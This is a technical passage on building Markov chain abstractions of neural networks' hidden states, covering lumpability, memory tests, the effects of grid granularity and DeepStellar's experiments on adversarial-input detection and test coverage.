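Du and colleagues describe their model as an over-approximation of the observed traces. Every recorded trace is a path through the model, but the model also allows new paths that join pieces of different traces. The network cannot follow some of these new paths. In the one-neuron example, the chain from coin flips can go from Low to Middle and straight back to Low, but no input sequence can make the network do this.

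But a model that covers every recorded trace can still miss some of the network's behavior. With alternating inputs, the one-neuron network enters the Middle cell and never leaves it. The resulting chain covers these recordings and gives the High cell a probability of zero, even though two 1s in a row would take the network there. Lattice automata likewise accept every recorded sequence that the network accepted, but may reject others that it accepts if there are too few recordings.

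A model checker's finding that a cell is unreachable therefore applies to the recorded transitions, not to the network. Running new inputs and counting the moves missing from the model shows roughly how large the gap is, and Marble reports such a rate for its models. The recordings alone also give a rough figure, the Good–Turing estimate, in which the probability that the next move is new is about the number of transitions seen exactly once divided by the number of all recorded moves. In the three short traces, three of the nine moves between cells occur only once, so the next move has about a one-in-three chance of being new. The estimate assumes that future inputs resemble the recorded ones, so it does not apply to inputs chosen to make the network fail.

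## When the partitioned process is really a Markov chain

Counting moves between cells always produces a transition matrix, even if the next cell depends on more than the current one. The sequence of cells is guaranteed to be Markov if the hidden state is itself a Markov process under the inputs in use and merging hidden states into cells preserves that property.

### Which inputs make the hidden state Markov

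Since h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t)), the past can affect the next hidden state only through h(t) and the input x(t). The hidden state is therefore Markov if earlier history gives no information about x(t) beyond what h(t) gives.

Independent inputs from a fixed distribution, such as coin flips, meet this requirement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) feed their networks independent Gaussian noise, so the hidden states are Markov by construction. If the inputs are independent and their distribution changes over time, the hidden state is still Markov but lacks the fixed transition probabilities of a DTMC.

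A network that takes its own output as input also meets the requirement. A language model computes probabilities for the next word from h(t), a program draws a word from them, and that word becomes the network's next input. The word's probability depends only on h(t). *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) describes the same arrangement for reasoning chains and production lines, where the update can be deterministic but the trajectories are still random because each action is drawn at random.

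There is no such guarantee for text that people wrote. Suppose the hidden state stores only the last input, so h(t+1) = x(t), and the input repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 forever. From h = 0, the next hidden state is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. But the previous hidden state determines which. If it was 1, the next is always 0, and if it was 0, the next is always 1.

A film-review classifier can have the same problem, because it is trained only to produce the final label and can discard information about which word comes next. A network trained to predict the next word is less prone to this. If its probabilities were exactly right, earlier words would not improve a prediction made from h(t), and the hidden state would be Markov even on human text.

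Even when the hidden state is Markov, its transition probabilities may be impossible to estimate by counting. In the one-neuron network with the update h(t+1) = (h(t) + x(t))/2, the binary digits of h record every input since the first 1, so knowing the past as well as h adds almost no information. But after the first 1 the network never returns to the same hidden state, so there are no repeated visits to count. Grouping hidden states into cells produces repeated visits, but the sequence of cells may not be Markov.

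### The Kemeny–Snell condition

Kemeny and Snell, who coined the term lumpability, found the exact condition for merging states safely, and Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, restate it. A Markov chain with transition matrix P is lumpable with respect to a partition if, for every pair of cells A and B, the total

Σ P(s, s′), with the sum running over the states s′ in B,

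is the same for every state s in A. These common values are the transition probabilities of the smaller chain. For a recurrent network, the probability that the next hidden state falls in B must be the same from every hidden state in A. Approximate bisimulation is a relaxed form of this condition.

The one-neuron network shows that the position of the cuts can matter more than their number. With coin-flip inputs, three partitions of its hidden states give different results:

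| Cuts | Number of cells | Lumpable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 3 | No |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 4 | Yes |

With one cut at 0.5, the next hidden state falls in the upper cell exactly when the input is 1, regardless of the previous hidden state. With three cells, the condition fails because only the lower half of the Middle cell can lead to Low. The four-cell partition puts those two halves in separate cells. Its cells correspond to the last two inputs, while those of the two-cell partition correspond to only the last input.

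The sequence of cells can occasionally be Markov even though the condition fails. *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (2026) calls this weak lumping, and calls the case where Kemeny and Snell's condition holds strong lumping. Suppose a cell contains two states, and the process leaves the cell with probability 0.4 from one and 0.6 from the other. Suppose also that every step ending in the cell is equally likely to land on either state. Then, whatever cells came before, the process is equally likely to be in either state, so the probability of leaving is always 0.5. Weak lumping could be enough for traces that all start from the zero vector, but the chain would be wrong about a run that an analyst starts from one of the two states.

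An arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can destroy exact lumpability. This follows from a proof by Gurvits and Ledoux, cited in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (Geiger and Temmel, 2012), that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense". A grid or k-means partition of a trained network would satisfy the condition exactly only by coincidence, so the analyst needs to know how large the violation is and which results it affects.

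### A cycle cut into two cells

Suppose a process always cycles through states 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Cell A contains 0, 1 and 2, and cell B contains only 3. The condition fails because the probability of moving to B is 0 from states 0 and 1 but 1 from state 2.

Counting transitions still gives a valid transition matrix. One in three moves out of A's states goes to B, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 1/3 and stays in A with probability 2/3. From B it always moves to A. The original process is deterministic, and all the randomness comes from merging its states. Atay and colleagues describe this as a typical effect of a many-to-one description.

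In the chain, a visit to A lasts more than three steps with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%. In the cycle, every visit lasts exactly three steps. Other quantities come out right:

| Quantity | Cycle | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of time in A | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Average length of a visit to A | 3 steps | 3 steps |
| Average time from one visit to B to the next | 4 steps | 4 steps |
| Average wait for B from a random moment in A | 2 steps | 3 steps |
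| Reaching B within three steps from a random moment in A | 100% | 70% |
| A visit to A lasting more than three steps | 0% | 30% |
| Being in B exactly four steps after being in B | 100% | 26% |

The first three rows agree for any partition, provided that the recording is long and the process keeps returning to every cell, because they depend only on the counts. The other four depend on how successive moves are related, which cannot be determined from the counts.

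Similarly, a chain that gets the overall acceptance rate right can still give the wrong probability of acceptance for a trace that reached a cell by a particular route. Results about deadlines, such as the probability of reaching a cell within n steps (a standard model-checking query), are equally unreliable, as are results about the longest possible stay and the order of events. But if the chain has no path from one cell to another, we can still conclude that no recorded trace went from the first to the second.

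Recording the inputs does not solve the problem. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example of an MDP in which actions a and b lead from state 1 to states 2a and 2b, respectively. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3, but from 2b to state 4. If 2a and 2b are merged, the probability that action a leads to state 3 is 1 if the previous action was a and 0 if it was b, so no single transition probability in the merged MDP is correct for both histories.

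### Experience from molecular simulation

For over 20 years, chemists have built Markov chains from recorded trajectories. They simulate a protein, describe its shapes in fewer dimensions, cluster the shapes and count the moves between clusters. Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026) collect the views of a dozen groups on these models in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, without trying to reach a consensus.

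Their experience broadly matches the cycle example. Bowman writes that timing results are more sensitive to a model's assumptions than long-run shares are, and that adding memory can improve the timing results. Giangreco and Caflisch warn that the long-run shares from such a model usually lie close to the shares in the recordings, so they do not show whether the simulation ran for long enough. *Src Kinase Conformational Activation*, a study of an enzyme, reports that a chain built from k-means clusters failed to predict average passage times. The pattern of connections between clusters and the ranking of clusters by progress towards the active form seemed more reliable. The study attributes the failure to both the partition and the short trajectories, so it does not isolate the effect of merging.

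A common remedy is to count moves over a longer interval, called the lag, and build a chain that advances several steps at a time. *Building predictive Markov models of ion channel permeation from molecular dynamics simulations* explains why this can help. A cell may contain several smaller states, and if the process moves between them quickly compared with the lag, where it entered the cell no longer affects where it goes next. In that study, however, the chain correctly predicted the electric current through the channel only at very short lags, where the Markov property was most doubtful.

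Longer lags are less promising for recurrent networks. Memory never fades in the cycle, and at a lag of four steps each cell leads back to itself. An LSTM is also built to keep information over many steps. A lag of ten steps would be longer than the nine-word film review that Dong and colleagues followed. It could also miss a short visit to a cell that a monitor should report.

### Testing for memory

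One test compares models with different amounts of memory on new data. A model of order k predicts the next cell from the last k cells, so a DTMC has order 1. The analyst fits the models to some of the traces and computes the average negative log-probability that each model gives to the next cell in the remaining traces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and lower values are better. For the cycle, the results are:

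| Order | Cells used for the prediction | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.562 |
| 1 | Current cell | 0.477 |
| 2 | Current and previous cell | 0.347 |
| 3 | Last three cells | 0 |

The second-order model predicts better than the first-order model, so the sequence is not first-order Markov. The third-order model predicts perfectly, because only A, A, A leads to B. Geiger and Temmel give the general rule that a stationary process has order k if and only if the earlier cells do not further reduce the uncertainty about the next cell once the last k cells are known.

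A second-order model needs far more data. With 553 cells, there are about 306,000 pairs of cells and 169 million triples, so it can do worse on new traces even if the process has memory, because most of its probabilities are estimated from few or no cases. Merging rare histories or using longer histories only where they change the prediction reduces this problem.

A test of multi-step predictions needs only pairs of cells. Let T(k) be the matrix estimated from moves k steps apart. If the sequence is Markov, then

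T(k) = T(1)^k,

apart from sampling error. Chemists call this the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, and *Markov State Models of protein-protein encounters* (2021) uses it to check chains built from clusters. In the cycle, the chain gives probabilities of 33%, 22% and 26% for being back in B after two, three and four steps. Direct counts give 0%, 0% and 100%.

The two tests detect different failures, so passing one is not enough. Suppose each trace begins with three coin flips and then repeats them forever. A second-order model does no better than a first-order one, because two successive symbols don't help predict the next. But the three-step prediction is no better than chance, even though each symbol recurs three steps later. Now suppose a trace consists of blocks of three symbols, two coin flips followed by a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. Any two symbols are independent, so every multi-step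 prediction is right. A second-order model still does better than a first-order one, because two successive symbols sometimes determine the next.

Access to the hidden states allows a stricter check. Atay and colleagues prove that earlier cells cannot add more information about the next cell than the exact current hidden state does. In the one-neuron network with three cells, the uncertainty about the next cell averages 1.25 bits given the current cell and 1 bit given the hidden state, so knowing earlier cells can reduce this uncertainty by at most 0.25 bits per step. A second-order model achieves half of that reduction, and each further order adds half as much as the one before. For a real network, an analyst can train a predictor of the next cell on the full hidden state and compare it with the chain. If a good predictor does almost no better than the chain, earlier cells can add little,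 but a weak predictor could give the same result even when they would add more.

### Transformers trained on a known chain

These tests show whether a sequence of cells is roughly Markov, but not whether its chain is correct. *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, first posted in May 2026 and later revised with new experiments, checks this using networks trained on processes with known transition probabilities. Each process is a hidden Markov model in which a four-state chain emits one of six symbols at every step, and the network receives only the symbols.

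The experiments use one transition matrix and three sets of symbol probabilities. In the easy version, the first state emits its most common symbol 78% of the time. In the hard version this falls to 24%, and the states' symbol distributions overlap heavily. For each version, five small two-layer transformers learned to predict the next symbol from 1,200 sequences of 40 symbols. Training continued until their loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor's.

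K-means then grouped the activations from one point in each transformer into four clusters. The true states served to match each cluster to a state, but not to place the cluster centres. The transition matrix came from separate sequences. Its error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true matrix,

Σ T(i, j) ln (T(i, j) / T̂(i, j)), with the sum running over j,

averaged over the four rows i. Here T is the true matrix and T̂ the estimate, and an error of 0 means that they are equal.

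| Source of the clusters | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained transformer, labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, untrained transformers with random weights did almost as well as the trained ones, so the matrix mainly reflects structure that was already present in the symbols and the architecture. Without that comparison, the result would look like good evidence that the trained transformers had learned the four-state process. Training clearly helped only in the medium version, where it lowered the error for all five networks, by 0.049 on average. In the hard version, the clusters were no better than random labels.

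Access to recent symbols does not by itself explain why the untrained transformers succeeded. K-means on a plain list of the last four symbols gave errors of 0.779 to 1.032, much worse than random labels, possibly because a plain list gives all four symbols equal weight.

The order tests follow the same pattern:

| Reduction in loss, in nats | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| From order 0 to order 1 | 0.104 | 0.032 | 0.0004 |
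| From order 1 to order 2 | 0.011 | 0.005 | Slightly negative |

In the easy and medium versions, most of the gain comes from the current cluster, but earlier clusters still add some information. For the true states, the transition matrix implies a first-order gain of about 0.32 nats, so even the easy clusters capture only a third of the predictable structure. In the hard version, neither a first-order nor a second-order model gives any improvement, because the clusters follow one another almost like independent draws. Such a sequence can pass a Markov test even though the current cluster is almost no help in predicting the next.

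Part of the error was unavoidable because the symbols do not fully reveal the state. An ideal observer would identify the right state 56% of the time in the easy version and 38% in the hard one. The clusters matched the right state 49% and 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The ideal observer keeps a probability for each of the four states and updates them all after every symbol. These probabilities take many different values, so four clusters have to group different sets of probabilities together.

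Two further experiments tested whether the clusters matter to the network's output. Replacing an activation with one from another sequence changed the output more if the replacement came from a different cluster. The difference in divergence was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one. The other experiment moved an activation to the centre of a cluster. In the easy version, using the centre for a chosen state lowered the divergence between the output and that state's symbol probabilities from 0.785 to 0.323, while using a wrong centre raised it to 0.938. In the hard version, the right and wrong centres worked equally well.

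A second transition matrix gave larger errors but the same decline from easy to hard. The experiments still favour the method because k-means was given the correct number of states. Transformers lack the update rule of a recurrent network. They attend to earlier positions at every step, so the current activation and the next symbol do not determine the next activation.

### Markov structure before training

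The same caution applies to untrained recurrent networks. Tiňo and colleagues explain that when the weights are small and random, each update shrinks the distance between hidden states, so histories with the same recent inputs lead to nearby states. Ginn and colleagues' penalty has the same effect.

K-means on such a network therefore groups histories by their most recent inputs. It places more centres where hidden states are dense, so it distinguishes longer histories there. The result resembles a variable-length Markov model, which predicts the next symbol from recent symbols and uses earlier ones only where they improve the prediction. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* proves that a machine with a fixed, finite memory of past inputs can approximate any such network as closely as desired.

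To measure how much training helped, Tiňo and colleagues used clusters to predict the next symbol in two sequences, one from a chaotic laser and one from an artificial language with nested structure. In the table, a score of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 is the score for assigning equal probability to each of the four symbols.

| Predictor | Laser | Nested language |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
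| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |

On the laser data, untrained networks already achieved most of the performance of trained ones. Training made a larger difference on the nested language, which requires the network to remember the first half of a string while it reads the second. It brought the score close to the calculated optimum of 0.477. These predictors still ran the network to find the next hidden state, so their scores do not measure how well a chain of clusters would predict.

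The one-neuron network with coin-flip inputs has learned nothing, yet its two-cell and four-cell partitions give exact Markov chains. Passing every Markov test is therefore no evidence that a chain describes what a network learned in training. To show that, the analyst needs to compare the chain with the untrained baseline.

### Discrete behaviour from continuous motion

Torre and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks to turn random noise into symbol sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model. The hidden Markov models had two to five hidden states and three output symbols. These networks are the opposite case, because training clearly changed them and their hidden states form a Markov process, but a natural partition of those states is probably not lumpable.

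Without noise, every trained network settled at a single point, rather than having a separate resting point for each state of the model. With noise, the hidden state moved around closed orbits, lingering in slow regions that each favoured one output and crossing quickly between them. Each slow region had a "kick-zone" next to it, where a small push from the noise could start a crossing that was nearly deterministic from then on. In a network trained on a two-state model, silencing a few neurons that trigger the crossings trapped the hidden state in its slow region.

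When the model's states formed a line, adding more states did not add slow regions. The networks produced the finer differences between states by changing how they read the output from the orbit. K-means with k = 5 on a network that imitates five such states could therefore return five clusters that do not correspond to five separate regions.

Suppose an analyst combines each slow region with its kick-zone into one cell. A hidden state that has just arrived is unlikely to leave at the next step, but one in the kick-zone may be about to leave. The two states have different probabilities of moving to the next cell, so Kemeny and Snell's condition fails, as it does for cell A of the cycle. A chain built from this partition can match the average visit length and still predict too many very short and very long visits.

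Torre and colleagues used four measures to compare networks and models. Three of them cover the frequency of each output, the frequency of each pair of successive outputs and how often the output changes. A chain can reproduce all three and still have the wrong visit lengths. The fourth measure compares whole sequences.

*Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* treats memory of this kind as a sign that the model needs a larger state space. Here the missing information is the position on the orbit. The analyst could supply it by giving the kick-zones their own cells, or by splitting a cell according to the path that led into it.

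## How granularity changes size, determinism and usefulness

Smaller cells can remove hidden memory from a chain, but they also leave fewer recorded visits to each abstract state. The main measurements of this trade-off come from *DeepStellar* (Du et al., 2019), which built chains for four networks, each at 13 settings of k, the number of retained components, and m, the number of intervals per component. Two were versions 0.1.1 and 0.3.0 of DeepSpeech, Mozilla's speech recogniser. The other two, an LSTM and a GRU, classified handwritten digits from MNIST.

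### The size of thirteen grids

The first five columns below describe DeepSpeech 0.1.1, whose state vector has 4,096 numbers. Dividing the number of transitions by the number of states gives the average number of different successors per state. The last column gives the same average for the image LSTM.

| k, m | Possible boxes | Abstract states | Transitions | Successors per state | Successors per state, image LSTM |
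|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 25 | 26 | 187 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 2, 10 | 100 | 88 | 1,067 | 12.1 | 8.0 |
| 2, 20 | 400 | 325 | 8,185 | 25.2 | 13.3 |
| 2, 40 | 1,600 | 1,221 | 74,936 | 61.4 | 21.8 |
| 2, 80 | 6,400 | 4,700 | 733,007 | 156.0 | 22.4 |
| 3, 5 | 125 | 107 | 1,416 | 13.2 | 8.6 |
| 3, 10 | 1,000 | 595 | 13,643 | 22.9 | 9.8 |
| 3, 20 | 8,000 | 3,811 | 179,925 | 47.2 | 10.3 |
| 3, 40 | 64,000 | 26,154 | 2,480,927 | 94.9 | 6.0 |
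| 3, 80 | 512,000 | 183,724 | 18,408,782 | 100.2 | 2.6 |
| 6, 10 | 1 million | 65,550 | 2,567,944 | 39.2 | 4.0 |
| 6, 20 | 64 million | 1,373,236 | 23,057,145 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| 6, 40 | 4.1 billion | 15,804,002 | 38,324,511 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

At the coarsest setting, the grid has 25 boxes, but one network has 26 states and the other three have 27 or 28. Du and colleagues do not explain the extra states. Boxes just outside the bounds, or a separate state for the start of a trace, could account for them.

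With two components, the hidden states occupy 73% of the boxes even at m = 80, and doubling m nearly quadruples the number of states in the chain. With six components, the hidden states occupy 7% of the boxes at m = 10 and 0.4% at m = 40. Doubling m could multiply the number of chain states by up to 64, but it multiplied that number by 21 from m = 10 to 20 and by 12 from m = 20 to 40. Hidden states reach only part of the six-dimensional space, and there can never be more occupied boxes than recorded hidden states.

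### Why the number of successors rises and then falls

Suppose the recordings contain N moves and the chain has S states. A state cannot have more than S successors, and the average number of successors cannot exceed N/S, because each distinct transition comes from at least one recorded move. S is the tighter limit for coarse grids, and N/S is tighter for fine ones.

Between these extremes, the number of successors grows because a finer grid divides the same spread of next positions into more boxes. Increasing m doesn't remove this spread, because hidden states in one box receive different inputs and, after PCA, also differ in the dropped components. With k = 2, the average number of successors rises from 7 at m = 5 to 156 at m = 80.

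At the finest settings, extra states add few new transitions because the recorded data are limited. For the image GRU, going from (3, 80) to (6, 40) raises the number of states from 101,417 to 215,680 but the number of transitions by only 2%, from 218,765 to 223,505. Nearly every distinct recorded move probably already had its own transition, so further splitting could only spread the same moves over more states. The average falls to 1.04 successors per state, which makes the chain look almost deterministic.

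Counting observed successors can make a fine partition look more deterministic than it is. One of Kolen's example rules doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. If we divide the range into m equal cells, doubling stretches each cell over exactly two cells, so every cell has two successors, however large m is. But if we record 1,000 moves from random starting points, the expected number of different successors observed per visited cell is close to 2/(1 + e^(−500/m)), which falls towards 1 as m grows.

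| Number of cells | Recorded moves per visited cell | True successors | Counted successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.02 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.00 |

With 100,000 cells, the chain makes the process look perfectly predictable, but about 99% of new moves would start from a cell that never appeared in the data used to build the chain. An analyst can avoid mistaking sparse data for predictability by counting successors only for states with many visits, or by checking the predicted successors on new traces.

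### One successor for each input

A low number of successors per state is also the wrong target for a chain that mixes all inputs together, because even a perfect DFA over two symbols can have two successors per state, one for each symbol. If a well-sampled chain for the image LSTM had 1.1 successors per state, the next part of the image would hardly affect which state the network moved to.

The more useful property is determinism for each input symbol, which Ginn and colleagues call input determinism. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* gives the exact condition on the network. For every cell s and symbol a, there must be one cell δ(s, a) such that

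f(h, a) lies in δ(s, a) for every hidden state h in s.

All hidden states in a cell must also produce the same output. Otherwise, a single cell covering the whole space would pass, since every input leads back to it.

Cells that are too coarse break this condition even when the network is perfectly regular. Jacobsson and colleagues give an example from a network trained to predict the next word of simple English sentences. In their five-state model, the word "woman" leads from one state to two others. The first, reached with probability 0.96, predicts that the sentence will continue, and the second, reached with probability 0.04, predicts that it will end. The test sentences have nouns in the middle and at the end, and the starting state contains hidden states from both positions. The model can therefore end a sentence in the middle, which the network never did on these sentences. The apparent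 randomness comes from merging the two positions, and separating them would remove it.

Coarse cells create false nondeterminism for each input, while very fine cells create false determinism because the data are sparse. Recording the input worsens the false determinism because it divides each state's visits among the symbols. A state that received a symbol only once necessarily has one recorded successor for that symbol. If the state never received the symbol, Jacobsson and colleagues call the transition "dead", since the recordings contain no evidence of where it leads.

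Some small networks satisfy the condition at a moderate granularity. *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports no conflicting transitions in any of its experiments with clusters. In one plotted example, the hidden states form five distinct groups, only one of which is accepting. The paper attributes the lack of conflicts to the continuity of the update, which sends nearby hidden states to nearby hidden states. But nearby states can still fall in different cells, so continuity is enough only if the groups stay well away from the borders between cells.

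### Comparing two traces

Du and colleagues measured usefulness mainly by comparing traces. Let S(x) be the set of abstract states that the network visits on input x, and T(x) the set of transitions it makes. Their state similarity and transition similarity of two inputs x and y are

|S(x) ∩ S(y)| / |S(x) ∪ S(y)| and |T(x) ∩ T(y)| / |T(x) ∪ T(y)|.

Suppose one trace passes through states 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and another through 1, 2, 3, 3, 5. They share three of the five states, so their state similarity is 0.6. They share two of the six distinct transitions, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, so their transition similarity is 0.33. For the spoken sentences "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", the state similarity at granularity (3, 5) was 0.71 and the transition similarity was 0.64.

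Neither measure uses the transition probabilities or visit counts, so the results below test the grid and the sets of recorded states and transitions, but not whether the Markov chain's probabilities are right.

Comparing traces by the boxes they share is uninformative at either extreme of granularity. When the grid is very coarse, most traces visit nearly all the boxes, so every similarity is close to 1, and when it is very fine, two traces share almost no boxes, so every similarity is close to 0.

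Du and colleagues used similarity to detect adversarial inputs. For speech, they took the recogniser's transcript of a clip and converted it back to audio with a text-to-speech program. The original and synthetic clips should produce similar traces if the transcript is right, and less similar ones if an attacker has altered the original to change its transcript. For images, they compared each input with training images of the digit the network predicted, drawn from a set of 50 per digit. A simple classifier then used the average similarity to decide whether the input was adversarial.

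The score is the AUROC, the chance of ranking an adversarial input as more suspect than an ordinary one (50% for guessing). The table orders the settings by the number of states they produce for DeepSpeech 0.1.1. The image column is for the LSTM under FGSM, one of the three attack methods. The last column comes from a separate experiment on slightly altered speech.

| k, m | States (speech) | Speech, by states | Speech, by transitions | Images, by states | Correlation with transcript changes |
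|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 26 | 49.8 | 67.7 | 78.0 | −0.25 |
| 2, 10 | 88 | 59.5 | 84.7 | 83.1 | −0.27 |
| 3, 5 | 107 | 69.4 | 85.4 | 87.0 | −0.34 |
| 2, 20 | 325 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 83.4 | −0.35 |
| 3, 10 | 595 | 89.3 | 85.2 | 90.1 | −0.39 |
| 2, 40 | 1,221 | 81.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 | −0.37 |
| 3, 20 | 3,811 | 85.3 | 50.0 | 89.4 | −0.38 |
| 2, 80 | 4,700 | 70.3 | 50.0 | 90.5 | −0.30 |
| 3, 40 | 26,154 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 90.6 | −0.31 |
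| 6, 10 | 65,550 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 89.8 | −0.54 |
| 3, 80 | 183,724 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 96.6 | −0.23 |
| 6, 20 | 1,373,236 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 86.9 | −0.40 |
| 6, 40 | 15,804,002 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 85.9 | −0.06 |

For speech, state similarity is useless at (2, 5), best at (3, 10) and useless again at (6, 40). Transition similarity peaks at a coarser setting, (3, 5), and drops to chance by (2, 40). This makes sense because a shared transition requires two successive boxes to match, so the measure becomes too strict sooner as the boxes shrink.

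The score depends on more than the number of states. The grid at (6, 10) has more than twice as many states as the one at (3, 40), but it scores 75.8, compared with 50.5 for the grid at (3, 40). The boxes at (6, 10) are four times as wide along the first three components, so two similar traces can still share some boxes.

For images, the best setting is much finer. For all three attack methods, state similarity scored highest at (3, 80), where the LSTM's chain has 78,259 states. At (6, 40) it still scored 79% to 86%. A finer setting may work for images because each image has several references, and the average over them can separate normal inputs from adversarial ones even if most comparisons share few boxes. A synthetic voice may also differ more from the original speaker than one handwritten 3 does from another.

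The speech result should be read with some caution. The test set contained 300 adversarial clips, made from the same 100 recordings as the clips used to train the detector. With a sample of this size, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the gap between 89.3 at (3, 10) and 85.3 at (3, 20) is only weak evidence of a real difference. Du and colleagues also picked the best of 26 speech scores after seeing them all, which tends to overstate the best score slightly. Each attack made the recogniser output one of 11 commands. If the commands were much shorter than the original sentences, the synthetic clips were shorter too, and that alone could have lowered the similarity.

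### Different tasks need different grids

The correlations in the last column come from 10,000 clips that Du and colleagues altered slightly, for example by changing the speed or adding noise. They compared each clip with its original and counted how many words of the transcript had changed. Higher similarity should go with fewer changes, so a more negative correlation is better. The correlation is strongest at (6, 10), at −0.54, and almost vanishes at (6, 40). For DeepSpeech 0.3.0, it is also strongest at (6, 10), at −0.62, and weakens to −0.40 at (6, 40).

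The same speech network therefore needs 595 states for one task and 65,550 for another. This is probably because an altered clip follows its original closely enough for their traces to share small boxes, while a synthetic reading of the same sentence shares only larger boxes with the original.

For the image networks, Du and colleagues instead report the Mann–Whitney U statistic, with values up to 311 million. They describe two samples of 10,000, for which U can be at most 100 million, so these figures are hard to interpret.

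Analysts often set the granularity with a score that doesn't depend on the task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score. For each point, this score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is higher when clusters are compact and well separated. But a single geometric score would select the same grid for both speech tasks, which need different grids.

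### Coverage of a test set

Du and colleagues also used the chains to judge how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a network. Basic state coverage is the share of the model's abstract states that the test inputs visit, and basic transition coverage is the share of its transitions that they take. Weighted state coverage weights each state by how often the training data visited it. If four states received 70%, 20%, 9% and 1% of the training visits and a test set reaches only the first two, its basic state coverage is 50% and its weighted state coverage is 90%. Only weighted transition coverage depends on the transition probabilities, which it uses as weights.

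The experiment started with 100 ordinary speech clips, then added either 1,100 slightly altered clips or 1,100 adversarial ones. The table gives basic coverage for DeepSpeech 0.1.1.

| k, m | Coverage of | Ordinary clips | With altered clips | With adversarial clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10 | States | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| 6, 10 | States | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| 6, 20 | States | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
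| 3, 10 | Transitions | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| 6, 10 | Transitions | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| 6, 20 | Transitions | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Du and colleagues conclude that finer models are more sensitive to adversarial inputs, because adding such inputs raises their coverage by a larger percentage. Adversarial clips raise state coverage by 9% of its starting value at (3, 10) and by 718% at (6, 20). Part of this difference comes from the starting values, since coverage of 67.9% at (3, 10) can rise by at most 47%, while coverage of 1.7% at (6, 20) can rise more than fiftyfold.

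The altered clips are a fairer comparison, because adding 1,100 clips of any kind raises coverage. At (3, 10), the adversarial clips covered no more states than the altered ones. They covered 1.4 times as many at (6, 10) and 1.9 times as many at (6, 20), so finer grids separate the two groups better. For transitions, the advantage is largest at (6, 10) and disappears at (6, 20), although the rounded figures there are too small for a precise comparison. Du and colleagues suggest the adversarial clips may cover more because their transcripts contain more errors.

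Du and colleagues also used coverage to search for errors in the image networks. The program takes an image from a queue and changes it slightly, for example by rotating it. If the network misclassifies the changed image, the program records an error. If the network classifies it correctly but visits a new state, the program adds the changed image to the queue. A second version checks for new transitions instead of new states. Each search started from 100 images and ran for six hours at (3, 10), and the results were averaged over five runs.

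| Search method | Errors, LSTM | Transition coverage, LSTM | Errors, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| New states | 87,596 | 53% | 69,777 |
| New transitions | 41,614 | 96% | 35,228 |
| Random changes | 2,219 | 74% | 19,738 |
| DeepTest, on the unrolled network | 300 | 26% | 244 |

Searching for new states found 39 times as many errors as random changes did for the LSTM and 3.5 times as many for the GRU, which is good evidence that the abstract states are useful for testing. But searching for new transitions reached far higher coverage and found only half as many errors, so higher coverage does not guarantee finding more errors. Every search used the same grid, so we cannot tell from this experiment which granularity finds the most errors.

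### Kolen's objection

If the best grid depends on the task, the extracted states may reflect the analyst's measurement more than the network, as Kolen objects. Kolen points out that in automata theory two states are the same only if all their future outputs match, and that a partition based on position does not check this.

In one example, Kolen runs a three-neuron network from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The output is A if the first neuron is below zero and B otherwise. All the points give A at the start, but after 17 steps some give B, and after 50 steps the points have spread over the whole region the network can reach. Kolen concludes that no partition of such a network's states, however fine, can prevent states in the same cell from eventually having different futures. The doubling rule behaves the same way, since every cell has two successors at every resolution.

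In a second example, a dot moves round a circle at constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. This gives runs of r's and l's whose lengths differ by at most one. The sequences from dots of all speeds form a context-free language, which no finite automaton can recognise because it would have to count arbitrarily long runs. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same motion produces a context-sensitive language, which is in a more complex class.

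The choice of regions affects a Markov chain in the same way. Suppose the observer sees the dot eight times per turn. With two equal regions, the chain leaves a region with probability 1/4 at each step. With four regions the probability is 1/2, and with eight it is 1. The same process therefore looks random with two or four regions and deterministic with eight.

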